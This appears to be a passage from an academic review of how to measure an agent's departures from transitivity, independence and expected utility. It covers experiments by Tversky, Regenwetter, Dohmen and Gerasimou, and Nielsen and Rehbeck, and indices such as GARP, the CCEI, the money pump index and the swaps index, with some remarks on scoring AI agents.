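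Indifference breaks no axiom, but it can produce cycles. An agent that is indifferent between three lotteries may choose at random from each pair. Two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles, so the agent looks intransitive a quarter of the time even though it complies perfectly. Many statistical models of choice don't allow for indifference. Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, note that when utilities fluctuate at random, as these models commonly assume, two options have exactly equal utility with probability zero, and the slightest change breaks the tie. Such a model poorly describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference a single grain of sugar makes, because she is indifferent over a range of amounts.

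Changing preferences are harder to deal with, because an agent could satisfy the axioms at every moment and still produce a record of choices full of cycles.

### Tversky's gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky published the best-known experiment on intransitive choice in 1969. Eight students chose between five gambles, two at a time. Each student saw all ten pairs 20 times, with decoy questions in between, and had to pick one gamble each time. Since students didn't always choose the same gamble from a pair, Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it at least half the time. He then tested whether these majority preferences were transitive, a condition known as weak stochastic transitivity. He found evidence of cycles and concluded that individuals could have intransitive preferences.

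This rule treats an agent as having one fixed preference plus errors. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate the problem with an advisor whose student offers her a choice of meeting places. She always chooses the place nearest to where she has just been teaching. She teaches in three buildings, and from each of them the three places have a transitive order by distance. Across meetings, she chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. Tversky's rule therefore classifies her as intransitive, even though she follows a transitive order on every occasion.

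Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use what they call a mixture model. The agent may have a different ranking on each occasion, as long as every ranking is transitive. Writing P(A, B) for the probability that it chooses A over B, this implies the triangle inequality

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

Jim's advisor just satisfies it, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Another student's advisor chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. His majority preferences are transitive, so he passes Tversky's test. But he must prefer both A to B and B to C at least 80% of the time, and any transitive ranking with both preferences puts A above C. If his rankings were always transitive, he would choose A over C at least 80% of the time, not 70%. He therefore violates the inequality, while Jim's advisor satisfies it but fails Tversky's test.

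When the mixture model is applied to real data, most of the evidence for intransitivity disappears. Regenwetter and colleagues tested 107 sets of answers pooled across participants. The choice frequencies fell outside the model in 12 of them, and only four of those departures were statistically significant, no more than a 5% error rate would produce by chance. They reach the same conclusion about the individual data they reanalysed, including Tversky's. Even by Tversky's own criterion, his results had been in doubt since 1985, when Iverson and Falmagne corrected his statistics and found that only one of his students' violations was significant. In 2005 Myung and colleagues compared several models by Bayesian methods and again supported Tversky's conclusion, but Regenwetter and colleagues object that the comparison left out the mixture model.

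There is still a case for intransitivity. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, review six replications of Tversky's task and fit a model that yields either transitive or intransitive preferences, depending on its parameters. It fits most individuals very well, and many of them predictably violate weak stochastic transitivity. The advisor's excuse is also less convincing for Tversky's students. *Intransitive and Transitive Preferences* notes that he tested them within a fairly short period and kept the context as constant as he could, so it isn't clear what would have kept changing their rankings.

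The triangle inequality also can't detect every violation of transitivity. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, a reply to Regenwetter and colleagues, identifies the assumption that a person draws at random from a mixture of preferences at each choice. An agent's preferences might always form a cycle, running one way on odd days and the other way on even days. It would then choose each option half the time in every pair and pass the test, since 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 is well below 1. The cycle is visible in the agent's answers from any single day, but not in the overall frequencies. A tester should therefore ask all the pairs in a set close together, repeat the whole set later, and keep each round's answers separate.

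Changing preferences can't explain the common-ratio effect. At any moment, an expected utility maximiser prefers the 3,000 in both pairs or in neither, so even if its utilities keep changing, it should take the 3,000 equally often in both. Mistakes can make the frequencies differ, because the options in the second pair are closer in value and so easier to misjudge. But if the maximiser's preference is stable and it errs less than half the time, it should still choose the same amount more often than not in both pairs. An agent that takes the 3,000 in 18 of 20 trials with the first pair and the 4,000 in 16 of 20 with the second has therefore very probably violated independence.

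A single answer from each of many people is weaker evidence, since some people may hold their preferences more firmly than others and make fewer mistakes. Chambers and Echenique cite McGranaghan and colleagues, who argue that adding a fairly small random disturbance to expected utility can account for many of its best-known failures.

### Seventy-five decisions

*Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2024) reports an experiment designed to find out how much inconsistency disappears with practice and how much of it is indifference. In the experiment, 308 people in the UK and Germany chose from each of 15 menus of lotteries five times, without feedback. The menus drew on seven lotteries with prizes between 0 and 24 pounds or euros. Nine menus contained two lotteries, four contained three and two contained four. People could also answer "I'm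 not choosing now". At the end, the experimenters drew one of the 75 decisions at random and paid out the chosen lottery. Anyone who had put off that decision had to make it then, and lost half a pound or half a euro.

The nine two-lottery menus contained five sets of three for testing transitivity. The single test of independence used two pairs of lotteries. In the first pair, one lottery gave a 30% chance of 10 and a 45% chance of 20, and the other gave a 40% chance of 9 and a 35% chance of 24. Both left a 25% chance of nothing and had an expected value of 12. Each lottery in the second pair gave a 50% chance of playing the corresponding lottery from the first pair and a 50% chance of nothing. Neither pair includes a safe option that would pull people towards one answer, as the common-ratio test does.

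The April 2025 version of *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* reports that in the first round of 15 decisions, 34% of people chose as ordinal utility maximisers with strict preferences would, and 24% as expected utility maximisers would. By the last round, these figures had risen to 57.5% and 40%. The share violating transitivity fell from 25% to 12%, and the average time per decision fell from 20.7 seconds to 8.1. Violations of independence fell less, from 32% to 25%, and that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The proportion who declined to choose at least once stayed at about 15%. A tester who stopped after one round would have classed as inconsistent many people who later became consistent without anyone correcting them.

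Dohmen and Gerasimou also pooled all five rounds, treating all the lotteries a person chose from the same menu as tied for that person's favourite. Counted this way, 80 people (26%) were ordinal utility maximisers throughout, 46 of them with at least one indifference. Fifty-three people (17%) were expected utility maximisers throughout, 21 of them with indifferences. Nobody's pooled choices contained a strict cycle, in which the person always chose A over B, B over C and C over A.

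Pooling can also create violations. Someone who ranks A above B above C but once chooses C over A by mistake will seem indifferent between A and C, which is incompatible with the other two preferences. Roughly half of the participants violated transitivity in the pooled data, far more than in any single round. Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak warned in 1959 that reading every inconsistency as indifference would probably make indifference "all-pervasive". Some of the apparent indifference in this experiment was certainly error, because a few people switched between two lotteries when one was plainly better.

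Even good data may not settle whether a person's preferences vary or are stable with some indifferences. Dohmen and Gerasimou found that 68 people met their two conditions for possible random utility maximisers, whose preferences vary from one occasion to the next. Of these, 65 were also among the 80 people who fitted a single stable ranking with indifferences. They used response times to separate the two explanations, on the theory that people decide faster when their preferences are clear, and judged 40 of the 65 more likely to have stable preferences. This split is tentative because the cut-off was the median time of 15 people.

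### First choices or revised choices

When people had chosen differently from the same pair of lotteries in the first and last rounds, Dohmen and Gerasimou asked which lottery they now preferred, without saying which they had chosen first. People named their later choice in 71% of cases and their earlier one in 25.5%, and in the rest they didn't know. This is a reason to treat early rounds as practice, provided the tester decides to do so in advance.

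Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people their own violations. They first presented 110 participants, mostly students, with six axioms as rules that could make choices for them. For example, if a participant accepted transitivity and chose A over B and B over C, the rule would choose A over C for them. About 85% accepted each axiom. To check that people weren't simply agreeing with every rule they saw, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, and only about 10% accepted those. Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to provoke violations. They violated axioms they had accepted 30% of the time and axioms they hadn't accepted 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

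Finally, the participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the rule, or leave both as they were. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the procedure for independence alone with 500 people online. The table gives the percentage of conflicts that ended in each of these ways (a few ended differently).

| Rule (number of conflicts) | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
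|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms, laboratory (468) | 47 | 13 | 37 |
| Transitivity, laboratory (41) | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Independence, laboratory (96) | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory (29) | 24 | 28 | 38 |
| Independence, online (471) | 31 | 24 | 40 |
| Opposite of independence, online (216) | 31 | 22 | 41 |

The results for transitivity support Nielsen and Rehbeck's view that many violations are mistakes. People who noticed a cycle usually removed it, and nobody changed their choices to fit the opposite rule. The evidence that violations of independence are mistakes is much weaker. Online, participants who had accepted the opposite of independence revised their choices to match that rule just as often as those who had accepted independence revised theirs to match independence. Revising in favour of independence was also not linked to more careful thinking. Participants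 who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped it (36% against 17%), but those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either (27% against 30%).

The conflicts that people left in place are hard to interpret. Some participants may have meant to keep both the rule and the exception. Others may have been tired. The share of conflicts people left alone rose from 31% at their first opportunity to revise under a given axiom to 40% at their last, though this difference could be due to chance.

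Whether to score an agent's first choices or its revised ones depends on what the score is for. A tester who wants to know how closely the agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser should score first choices, because those are the ones it will make when nobody prompts it to reconsider. There is a better case for revised choices if the score is meant to show how rational the agent is, since it seems harsh to penalise a mistake that the agent would correct as soon as it noticed. The tester should still report both scores, because the difference between them shows how many violations the agent corrects when prompted to reconsider.

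A tester who scores revised choices also needs a control like Nielsen and Rehbeck's. The agent must be as free to drop the axiom as to change its choices, and the tester should offer the opposite rule on the same terms. If the agent adjusts its choices to fit either rule, its revisions show only that it tends to go along with rules, and the tester should score only the original choices.

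## Turning violations into one score

Since the 1970s, economists have used single numbers to measure how inconsistent a set of choices is, mostly with data on purchases rather than on choices between lotteries. Purchases are convenient because prices determine which combinations of goods the buyer could have afforded. Prices also make it possible to measure the seriousness of a violation in money. A tester can apply some of the resulting indices to lotteries unchanged but has to adapt the others.

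### GARP and Afriat's theorem

Suppose a shopper buys a bundle of goods x¹ at prices p¹ and another bundle x² at prices p². The second bundle would have cost p¹·x² at the first prices. If p¹·x² ≤ p¹·x¹, she could have afforded x² but bought x¹, which reveals that she finds x¹ at least as good. If x² would have cost strictly less, she must strictly prefer x¹, because buying x² would have left her money for something extra.

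The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any chain of these preferences that leads back to its starting point and contains at least one strict preference. An agent that maximises a utility function U cannot produce such a chain, because it would require U(x¹) ≥ U(x²) ≥ … > U(x¹). Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967, showing that if a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function explains every purchase in it.

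The proof, which Polisson and Quah (2024) set out in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, builds the utility function out of the purchases. For each purchase t we look for a number φᵗ and a positive number λᵗ such that, for every s and t,

φˢ ≤ φᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ).

We can read φᵗ as the utility of the bundle xᵗ, and λᵗ as the utility of an extra dollar at the time of the purchase. Such numbers exist exactly when the record satisfies GARP. We then define U(x) as the lowest value of φᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ) over all the purchases. If the shopper could have afforded x on occasion t, x cost no more than xᵗ at those prices, so the second term is zero or negative and U(x) is at most φᵗ. The inequalities guarantee that U(xᵗ) equals φᵗ, so nothing she could have afforded had a higher utility than what she bought.

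*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes two ways to check a record of N purchases. One follows the chains, which takes on the order of N³ steps, and the other searches for the φs and λs by linear programming. Both assume that the shopper always wants more of something. Without this assumption, a constant utility function would explain any purchases, just as indifference could explain anything the twitching robot did.

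The function that Afriat's method constructs is always continuous and concave (each extra unit of a good is worth no more than the last), so no finite record of such purchases can reveal a violation of either property, as Krishnamurthy's monograph points out. GARP also tests only whether the shopper maximises an ordinal utility function. Even if the goods are sums of money that depend on the toss of a coin, a shopper can satisfy GARP and violate independence, so expected utility requires separate indices.

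### Counting failed tests and counting bad choices

The simplest compliance score is the share of tests that an agent passes, such as the share of sets of three lotteries without a cycle. However, one odd answer can make the agent fail many tests. In the example from Regenwetter and colleagues with 102 numbered options, a single exception to the ranking could produce anywhere from one to 100 cycles. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) reports that the economist Caradonna has proposed counting only cycles that are independent of one another, so that cycles which follow automatically from others don't add to the count.

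Houtman and Maks proposed in 1985 to count choices instead of tests. Their index is the largest share of the choices that a single ranking can explain. With 102 options there are 5,151 pairs, so an agent that departs from its ranking on one pair scores 5,150/5,151, however many cycles that causes. Finding the largest consistent set of choices is hard for big records, though modern solvers usually do it quickly. More seriously, the index counts every bad choice equally, whether the agent took its second favourite from a menu of twenty or the option it likes least.

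Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, propose an index that does take this into account. Take any ranking P of the options. For each choice, count the available options that P places above the chosen one. These are the options that would have to swap places with the chosen one for the choice to make sense. The swaps index is the average count under whichever ranking makes it smallest:

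I = min over P of Σ f(A, a) × (number of options in menu A that P ranks above a),

where f(A, a) is the share of the record in which the agent faced menu A and chose a.

Suppose a traveller chooses Cardiff over Bangkok seven times, Cardiff over Amsterdam once, Bangkok over Amsterdam once, and Cardiff once when all three are on offer. These ten choices fit the ranking Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam. The traveller is then offered all three again and makes a mistake. Choosing Amsterdam takes two swaps to explain, so the index is 2/11. Choosing Bangkok takes one, so the index is 1/11. The largest consistent subset contains 10 of the 11 choices in either case. Counting conflicts between pairs of choices makes choosing Bangkok, the milder mistake, look worse. It conflicts with eight earlier choices, while choosing Amsterdam conflicts with only three, because the tester happened to offer Cardiff against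 Bangkok so often.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the swaps index is the only index, up to a choice of unit, with seven properties they consider desirable. The largest consistent subset has all of them except the one that requires a bad choice from a large menu to count as much as the same choice from two smaller menus that divide up the other options. They also show that the ranking behind the swaps index is the agent's true ranking under many models in which the agent makes random mistakes. That ranking can be wrong if the agent often fails to notice good options.

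These two indices give the same result when the tester offers lotteries two at a time. Only one option can rank above the chosen one in a pair, so the number of swaps equals the number of choices that the ranking fails to explain. The basic swaps index treats every step in the ranking as equally large. Reversing two cups of coffee that differ by a grain of sugar counts as one swap, and so does reversing $10 and death. Apesteguia and Ballester allow for weights on the swaps, but the tester has to get the weights from somewhere other than the choices.

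### Measuring violations in money

*On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2022) gives an example with two purchases that is enough to compare the indices that use prices. A shopper spends 1 on the bundle (0.4, 0.8) at prices (0.5, 1), and 1 on the bundle (1, 0) at prices (1, 0.5). The second bundle would have cost 0.5 at the first prices, and the first bundle would have cost 0.8 at the second prices. Each time she passed over the other bundle although it was cheaper, so she violates GARP. Either purchase is consistent by itself, so the largest consistent subset contains half of the purchases.

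The critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI, is the largest fraction of each budget that we can count without producing a GARP violation. Afriat introduced it in 1973. If we count 90% of each budget, a purchase reveals a preference only over bundles that would have cost at most 0.9. Both bundles still qualify, so the violation remains. Once the fraction falls below 0.8, the second purchase no longer reveals anything about the first bundle, and the violation disappears. The CCEI is therefore 0.8. (The violation is still there at exactly 0.8, so strictly speaking the CCEI is the limit of the fractions that work.)

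The money pump index comes from Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*. They imagine a trader who knows what the shopper will buy and gets it at the other set of prices. The trader buys (1, 0) for 0.5 and sells it to her for 1, then buys (0.4, 0.8) for 0.8 and sells it to her for 1. The profit is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 on total spending of 2, so the index is 0.35. For a longer cycle of purchases the index is

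Σ pᵏ·(xᵏ − xᵏ⁺¹) / Σ pᵏ·xᵏ,

where the bundle after the last one is the first. The trader is fictional, and the index doesn't assume that anyone will actually exploit the shopper.

The money pump index adds up all the gaps in a cycle, while the CCEI depends only on the smallest, where the cycle is easiest to break. If the second bundle had cost 0.1 at the first prices instead of 0.5, the money pump index would rise to 0.55 and the CCEI would still be 0.8. Echenique and colleagues construct an extreme case with three purchases. The first two reveal that bundle 1 is at least as good as bundle 2 and that bundle 2 is at least as good as bundle 3, in each case because the two bundles cost exactly the same. In the third, the agent buys bundle 3 for $1 when bundle 1 cost one cent. Reducing the budgets by any amount breaks the ties, so the CCEI is 1, a perfect score, while the money pump index is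 0.825.

A tester can avoid exact ties by drawing prices at random from a continuous range, as Andrews (2026) shows in *Revealed Rationality*, a proposal for evaluating and training AI systems with such indices. Andrews also notes a fault in the money pump index, which can jump when choices change only slightly. In the two-purchase example, as the cost of the second bundle at the first prices rises towards 1, the index falls towards 0.1. It then drops to zero when the shopper can no longer afford the bundle, because the violation has gone. The CCEI rises smoothly to 1.

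More purchases can produce many cycles, which the tester has to combine. In Kader's example, a shopper's three purchases form three cycles, with money pump indices of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.2, which average 0.19. Averaging soon becomes impractical, since 26 purchases could in principle form about 4 × 10²⁵ cycles. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013) proved in a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* that no fast method for computing the exact average is likely to exist. Kader estimates the average from a random sample of cycles, and finds that cycles of up to four purchases give almost the same answer.

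Echenique, Lee and Shum applied their index to two years of supermarket food purchases by 494 American households, grouped into four-week periods. A pass-or-fail test would class 396 of the households (80%) as irrational because they violated GARP. But the average money pump was only about 6% of spending, or $12.80 out of a monthly food bill of $213. Errors in the recorded prices, mostly from unrecorded coupons, could have produced violations of that size. Their test for such errors tends to attribute real violations to error, but they had to assume errors a fifth as large before it rejected that explanation for even 5% of the violations. The money pump index and the CCEI agreed fairly well for cycles of two purchases (a correlation of 0.78) and less well for cycles of four (0.52), as expected if the CCEI ignores all but one gap.

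### Alice and Bob

Echenique thinks the CCEI is a misleading way to rank agents, and he illustrates why with two invented agents, Alice and Bob. Both have a budget of 1 in each of ten periods. Prices are (1/3, 1) in odd periods and (1/2, 1/2) in even ones. Each agent has two sets of tastes. Under the first set, they spend 10% of the budget on the first good and 90% on the second. Under the second set, they do the reverse. Alice follows the first set until she switches to the second in the tenth period. Bob follows the first set in odd periods and the second in even ones.

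Alice and Bob each buy (0.3, 0.9) in odd periods when they have the first set of tastes, and (1.8, 0.2) in even periods when they have the second. The second bundle would have cost 0.8 at the odd prices, and the first would have cost 0.6 at the even prices, so any purchase of one bundle and any purchase of the other together violate GARP until we count less than 0.8 of each budget. The CCEI is therefore 0.8 for both people, although Alice has five conflicting pairs of purchases and Bob has twenty-five. Their largest consistent subsets differ in size, because dropping Alice's tenth period removes all her violations and keeps 0.9 of her periods, while Bob has to lose five periods, which keeps 0.5 of his.

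Averaging the money pump index over conflicting pairs does no better than the CCEI here, because each pair yields (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3 in either record. The table compares the scores for all these records. A higher money pump index means worse violations, and a higher value in the other columns means better compliance.

| Record | Pairs without a conflict | Largest consistent subset | CCEI | Money pump index, averaged over conflicting pairs |
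|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echenique's two purchases | 0 of 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Kader's three purchases | 1 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Alice | 40 of 45 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Bob | 20 of 45 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The shopper with three purchases ranks last by the CCEI and first by the money pump index. So whether one agent is closer to a utility maximiser than another may depend on the index. The comparison is safest when the indices agree. When they don't, the tester has to decide whether the frequency or the size of violations matters more.

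Echenique also gives an example in which the CCEI ranks two agents in the wrong order. Each agent alternates between two sets of tastes, and the one whose tastes are further apart has the higher CCEI (up to 0.5, against about 0.42). This example is less convincing because it depends on how we measure the distance between tastes. Echenique uses the straight-line distance between the budget shares spent on each of four goods. If we instead add up the absolute differences in the shares, the distance is practically the same for both agents, because each agent's two sets of tastes hardly overlap. Alice and Bob have the same two sets of tastes and differ only in how often they switch, so their case doesn't depend on how we measure distance.

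### What a CCEI of 0.9 means

Echenique questions the usual interpretation of a CCEI of 0.8 in published papers, which is that the person wastes 20% of their income. The 20% can't be what the person could have saved while reaching the same utility, because no utility function fits the choices. It can't be what they could have saved on the same bundles either. In the two-purchase example, buying both bundles at the second prices would have saved 0.2 out of 2, or 10%, and buying each at the other's prices would have saved 35%.

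Polisson and Quah reply that the index has a clear meaning. If the CCEI is 0.9, there is a utility function under which the shopper could never have saved more than about 10% on any purchase while reaching the same utility. Under every utility function, she could have saved about 10% on at least one purchase. The CCEI therefore measures the worst purchase under the most favourable utility function. On this interpretation, Alice and Bob should tie because their worst purchases are equally bad.

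Polisson and Quah also explain why savings from exchanging purchases between occasions shouldn't count. Suppose someone buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and (2, 2) at prices (2, 2). Swapping the two bundles would have cut the total cost from 10 to 8. But these choices satisfy GARP, and the shopper is free to want more on one occasion than on another. The large bundle may have been for a feast that fell when food was expensive.

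Echenique recommends much the same wording, so the two sides disagree less about the index than about how people use it. The CCEI seems sound as a limit on the worst single choice, which may be what a user who fears one very bad decision wants, but it is a poor measure of how an agent usually behaves. Low values often come from a single observation, and further choices can lower the CCEI but never raise it, so an agent that has made 200 choices is at a disadvantage compared with one that has made 20. There is also no obvious pass mark. The economist Hal Varian suggested 0.95 for "sentimental reasons", since statisticians are used to that number.

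### Scores for random choosers

A high score means little if almost any choices would have earned it. For example, if one of two budgets contains everything in the other and more, no pair of purchases that uses up both budgets can violate GARP. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, point out that when people pass, it is hard to know whether economic theory has succeeded or the test was so easy that almost any choices would pass.

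*The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) proposes a benchmark based on simulated shoppers who divide each budget among the goods at random. The power of the test is the share of these shoppers who violate the axiom. At the prices in Echenique's two-purchase example, a shopper violates it only if she spends at most a third of the first budget on the first good and at least two thirds of the second budget on that same good. If she picks the shares at random, each has a one in three chance, so the power is only 1/9 and eight out of nine random shoppers get a perfect score. Accepting any CCEI of 0.8 or more lowers the power further, since 96% of random shoppers then pass.

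The economist Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success, which Beatty and Crawford apply to household purchases, is the actual pass rate minus the share of possible choices that would pass. That share is 8/9 for the two-purchase test, so an agent that passes scores 1 − 8/9 = 0.11 and an agent that fails scores 0 − 8/9 = −0.89. An agent therefore gets little credit for passing such an easy test and a large penalty for failing it.

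The same correction applies to choices between lotteries. Five lotteries form ten pairs, and there are 1,024 possible sets of answers to them. Only 120 of these are transitive, so an agent that flips a coin for every answer has a 12% chance of avoiding cycles altogether. However many lotteries there are, though, such an agent avoids cycles in 75% of the sets of three on average, so a score based on that percentage should treat 0.75 as the baseline for random choice. Some indices give random choosers even higher scores. In a test with three lotteries, and so three pairs, the largest consistent subset contains either all the answers or two thirds of them, and the average share for a random chooser is 0.92.

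But random choice may not be the right benchmark. When Echenique and colleagues simulated random shoppers with the budgets of their 494 households, only three or four violated GARP, compared with 396 of the real households. The test had almost no power by Bronars's standard, yet it detected violations in most of the real households. They conclude that a benchmark should represent a clearly irrational way of choosing, but admit that it is hard to say which, because there are many. In *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, Hjertstrand (2021) offers a partial remedy by simulating shoppers who spend only a fraction of their money at random. Varying the fraction shows how erratic an agent must be before the test is likely to detect a violation.

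Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, reverse the burden of proof. They assume that a consumer chooses at random, and conclude that she approximately maximises utility only if the data reject that assumption. This seems a sensible precaution before claiming that an agent is close to a maximiser. Andrews raises a related concern about language models' high CCEIs, which came from tests with only two goods and relatively few budgets.

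None of these benchmarks makes scores from different tests comparable. Echenique describes two three-good tests that use the same prices but attach them to different goods. Random shoppers do equally well on both. A shopper who switches between two particular sets of tastes gets a CCEI of about 0.2 on one test and has no violations on the other. To rank agents, a tester should therefore give them all the same questions, and run the simulated choosers through those questions too.

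### Adding violations of different axioms

The indices so far each measure departures from a single standard, usually the existence of some ordinal utility function. A score for the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms has to cover four standards. Averaging the pass rates, which is the obvious method, would give 81% to an agent that chooses by flipping a coin. Any agent would get full marks on two of the axioms, because forced choices can't violate completeness and no finite test can show a failure of continuity. The coin-flipper would also avoid cycles 75% of the time and give matching answers to the two pairs in an independence test 50% of the time.

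Leaving out the two free axioms doesn't settle how to weight the others. Suppose one agent passes 95% of the tests of transitivity and 60% of the tests of independence, and another passes 80% of each. The second agent scores higher with equal weights (80 to 77.5), but the first scores higher if transitivity counts double (83.3 to 80). Somebody who agrees with Fishburn's colleagues that transitivity is the more secure norm has a reason to give it more weight, but no reason to count it double rather than three or ten times. Changing the number of questions about each axiom doesn't avoid the choice, because in a pooled pass rate each axiom's weight is its share of the questions.

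If an agent makes two kinds of mistake, each rarely enough, Apesteguia and Ballester's index for both together is the sum of the indices for each, because both mistakes are departures from the same ranking and both are measured in swaps. Violations of transitivity and independence have no such common unit. We might measure a cycle by the number of answers the agent would have to change, and a failure of independence by how far a probability would have to move, which was at most two percentage points in the common-ratio example. The violations also overlap, since one wrong answer about lotteries A and B can both create a cycle with a third lottery and conflict with a choice between mixtures of A and B, so adding the two scores would count that mistake twice.

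A better method than the sum is to measure how much of the record would have to change for a single expected utility maximiser to have produced all of it. We can do this by extending the largest consistent subset, keeping as many answers as possible while requiring that one utility function over outcomes explain them all through expected utility. Each answer left out counts once, however many axioms it breaks. The tester still has to choose whether to measure the change in answers, probabilities or money, which can give different results, but no longer has to decide how heavily to weight a cycle against a failure of independence. Pass rates for the separate axioms remain useful for finding out what went wrong.

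### The second-best problem

Even with sensible weights, fixing a violation may not improve the agent. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) describes a general form of this problem in economics. When we can't meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting all the others isn't necessarily the next best option, and may be worse than breaking several of them.

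Repairing a violation of one axiom can create a violation of another. Imagine an agent that prefers A to B and C to D but can't compare any other pair. It violates completeness, but many utility functions agree with both of its preferences, so they are consistent with a maximiser's. Now suppose we make it fill the gaps, and it settles on B over C and D over A. It now satisfies completeness, but these four preferences form a cycle, so every utility function disagrees with at least one of them. Whether the repair took the agent further from a maximiser depends on how heavily we weight a missing preference compared with one that disagrees with the utility function.

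A repair can also remove every violation and leave the agent with preferences that serve its aims less well. Suppose an agent's aims would be best served by ranking A above B and B above C, but it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Reversing any one of these preferences removes the cycle. Reversing the third gives the ranking that best serves its aims. Reversing the first ranks B above C and C above A, which is consistent but agrees with the best ranking on only one pair out of three, whereas the cyclic preferences agreed on two. If purchases had revealed these preferences, every index in the table would still show an improvement.

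The philosopher Julia Staffel examines the corresponding problem for beliefs in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019). Ideally our degrees of belief would obey the laws of probability, but nobody's do, so she asks whether getting closer is any use. She measures incoherence by the distance from a person's degrees of belief to the nearest ones that obey those laws, and argues that reducing it in the right way can make us more accurate and less open to guaranteed betting losses.

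To see why the proviso matters, suppose you are 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't. If you lower both figures to 55%, you become more coherent, and your total squared error falls from 0.52 to 0.505 whether or not it rains. If you instead lower only your confidence in rain, to 40%, you become perfectly coherent. But if it then rains, your total squared error rises from 0.52 to 0.72.

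Staffel's defence of approximation doesn't automatically carry over from beliefs to preferences, because beliefs can be judged against the truth. When an agent removes a cycle from its preferences, the axioms don't determine which preference was mistaken. Evidence about that has to come from elsewhere, such as what the agent chooses after more thought or how well each repair serves a goal we already know it has. A tester who claims that a higher score makes an agent better therefore needs to check which preferences the agent changed.

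## Measuring the distance to expected utility

A person can satisfy GARP without maximising expected utility. To test for expected utility, researchers let people buy payoffs that depend on chance. They then calculate how much a person's choices or beliefs would have to change for an expected utility function to explain all the choices.

### Consistent choices that no expected utility maximiser would make

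Suppose an investor spends her money on tokens in two accounts. A random draw then picks one account, and she receives the tokens in it. On Monday she has $10, and a token costs $1 in account 1 and $2 in account 2. She buys 2 tokens in account 1 and 4 in account 2. On Tuesday she has $22 and the prices are swapped. She buys 8 tokens in account 1 and 6 in account 2.

These choices satisfy GARP, so her CCEI is 1. Monday's tokens would have cost $8 on Tuesday, so by choosing Tuesday's tokens she revealed that she prefers them. Her choice on Monday doesn't contradict this, because Tuesday's tokens would have cost $20 at Monday's prices, which was more than she could afford.

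But no expected utility maximiser with stable beliefs about the draw would have made both choices. On Monday she could have had 4 tokens in account 1 and 2 in account 2 for $8. She paid $2 more to have the larger amount in account 2, which makes sense only if she thought the draw was more likely to pick account 2. On Tuesday, swapping the amounts would again have saved her $2, so she must have thought account 1 was more likely. This is true whatever her utility function, as long as she prefers more tokens to fewer.

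Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, illustrate this kind of conflict with a figure that plots tokens in account 1 against tokens in account 2. Each budget is a straight line, and both accounts hold the same amount along the diagonal. On the diagonal, an extra token adds the same utility in either account, so the slope of an expected utility maximiser's indifference curve there depends only on the probabilities and must be the same at every point. The investor's choices lie on opposite sides of the diagonal and would require two different slopes. The CCEI can't detect this problem because shrinking a budget moves its line inwards without changing the slope.

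### The smallest distortion that makes the choices fit

If an expected utility maximiser buys some tokens in both accounts, the last dollar spent on each must add the same expected utility. Writing μ₁ and μ₂ for the probabilities of the accounts, p₁ and p₂ for the prices, and u′(x) for the utility of one more token when she already has x, this means that

μ₁u′(x₁) / μ₂u′(x₂) = p₁/p₂.

Echenique and colleagues assume that the agent is risk averse, so u′ falls as the number of tokens rises. The equation then implies a version of the law of demand. When account 2 becomes more expensive relative to account 1, the agent never responds by holding more tokens in account 2 and fewer in account 1.

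Their measure, e, is the smallest distortion of beliefs that makes a set of choices fit the equation. The agent may have different beliefs for each choice, as long as the odds between any two accounts stay within a factor of 1 + e of the true odds. The measure is the smallest e for which some risk-averse utility function then explains every choice, so an e of zero means that the choices fit expected utility exactly. If the draw is fair, the true odds are one to one. To fit the equation, our investor must believe on Monday that account 2 is at least twice as likely as account 1, and on Tuesday that account 1 is at least twice as likely as account 2. So 1 + e = 2, and e = 1.

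Instead of distorting beliefs, we could suppose that the investor misread the prices, or that the utility of a token varied randomly between accounts. Echenique and colleagues prove that e is the same in all three cases, and the equation shows why. Doubling the odds on account 2 halves the left-hand side, and so does doubling the utility of its tokens. Doubling the price ratio on the right-hand side changes the ratio of the two sides by the same factor. A tester can therefore compute e without deciding which of the three explanations is right, but can't use e to identify the right one.

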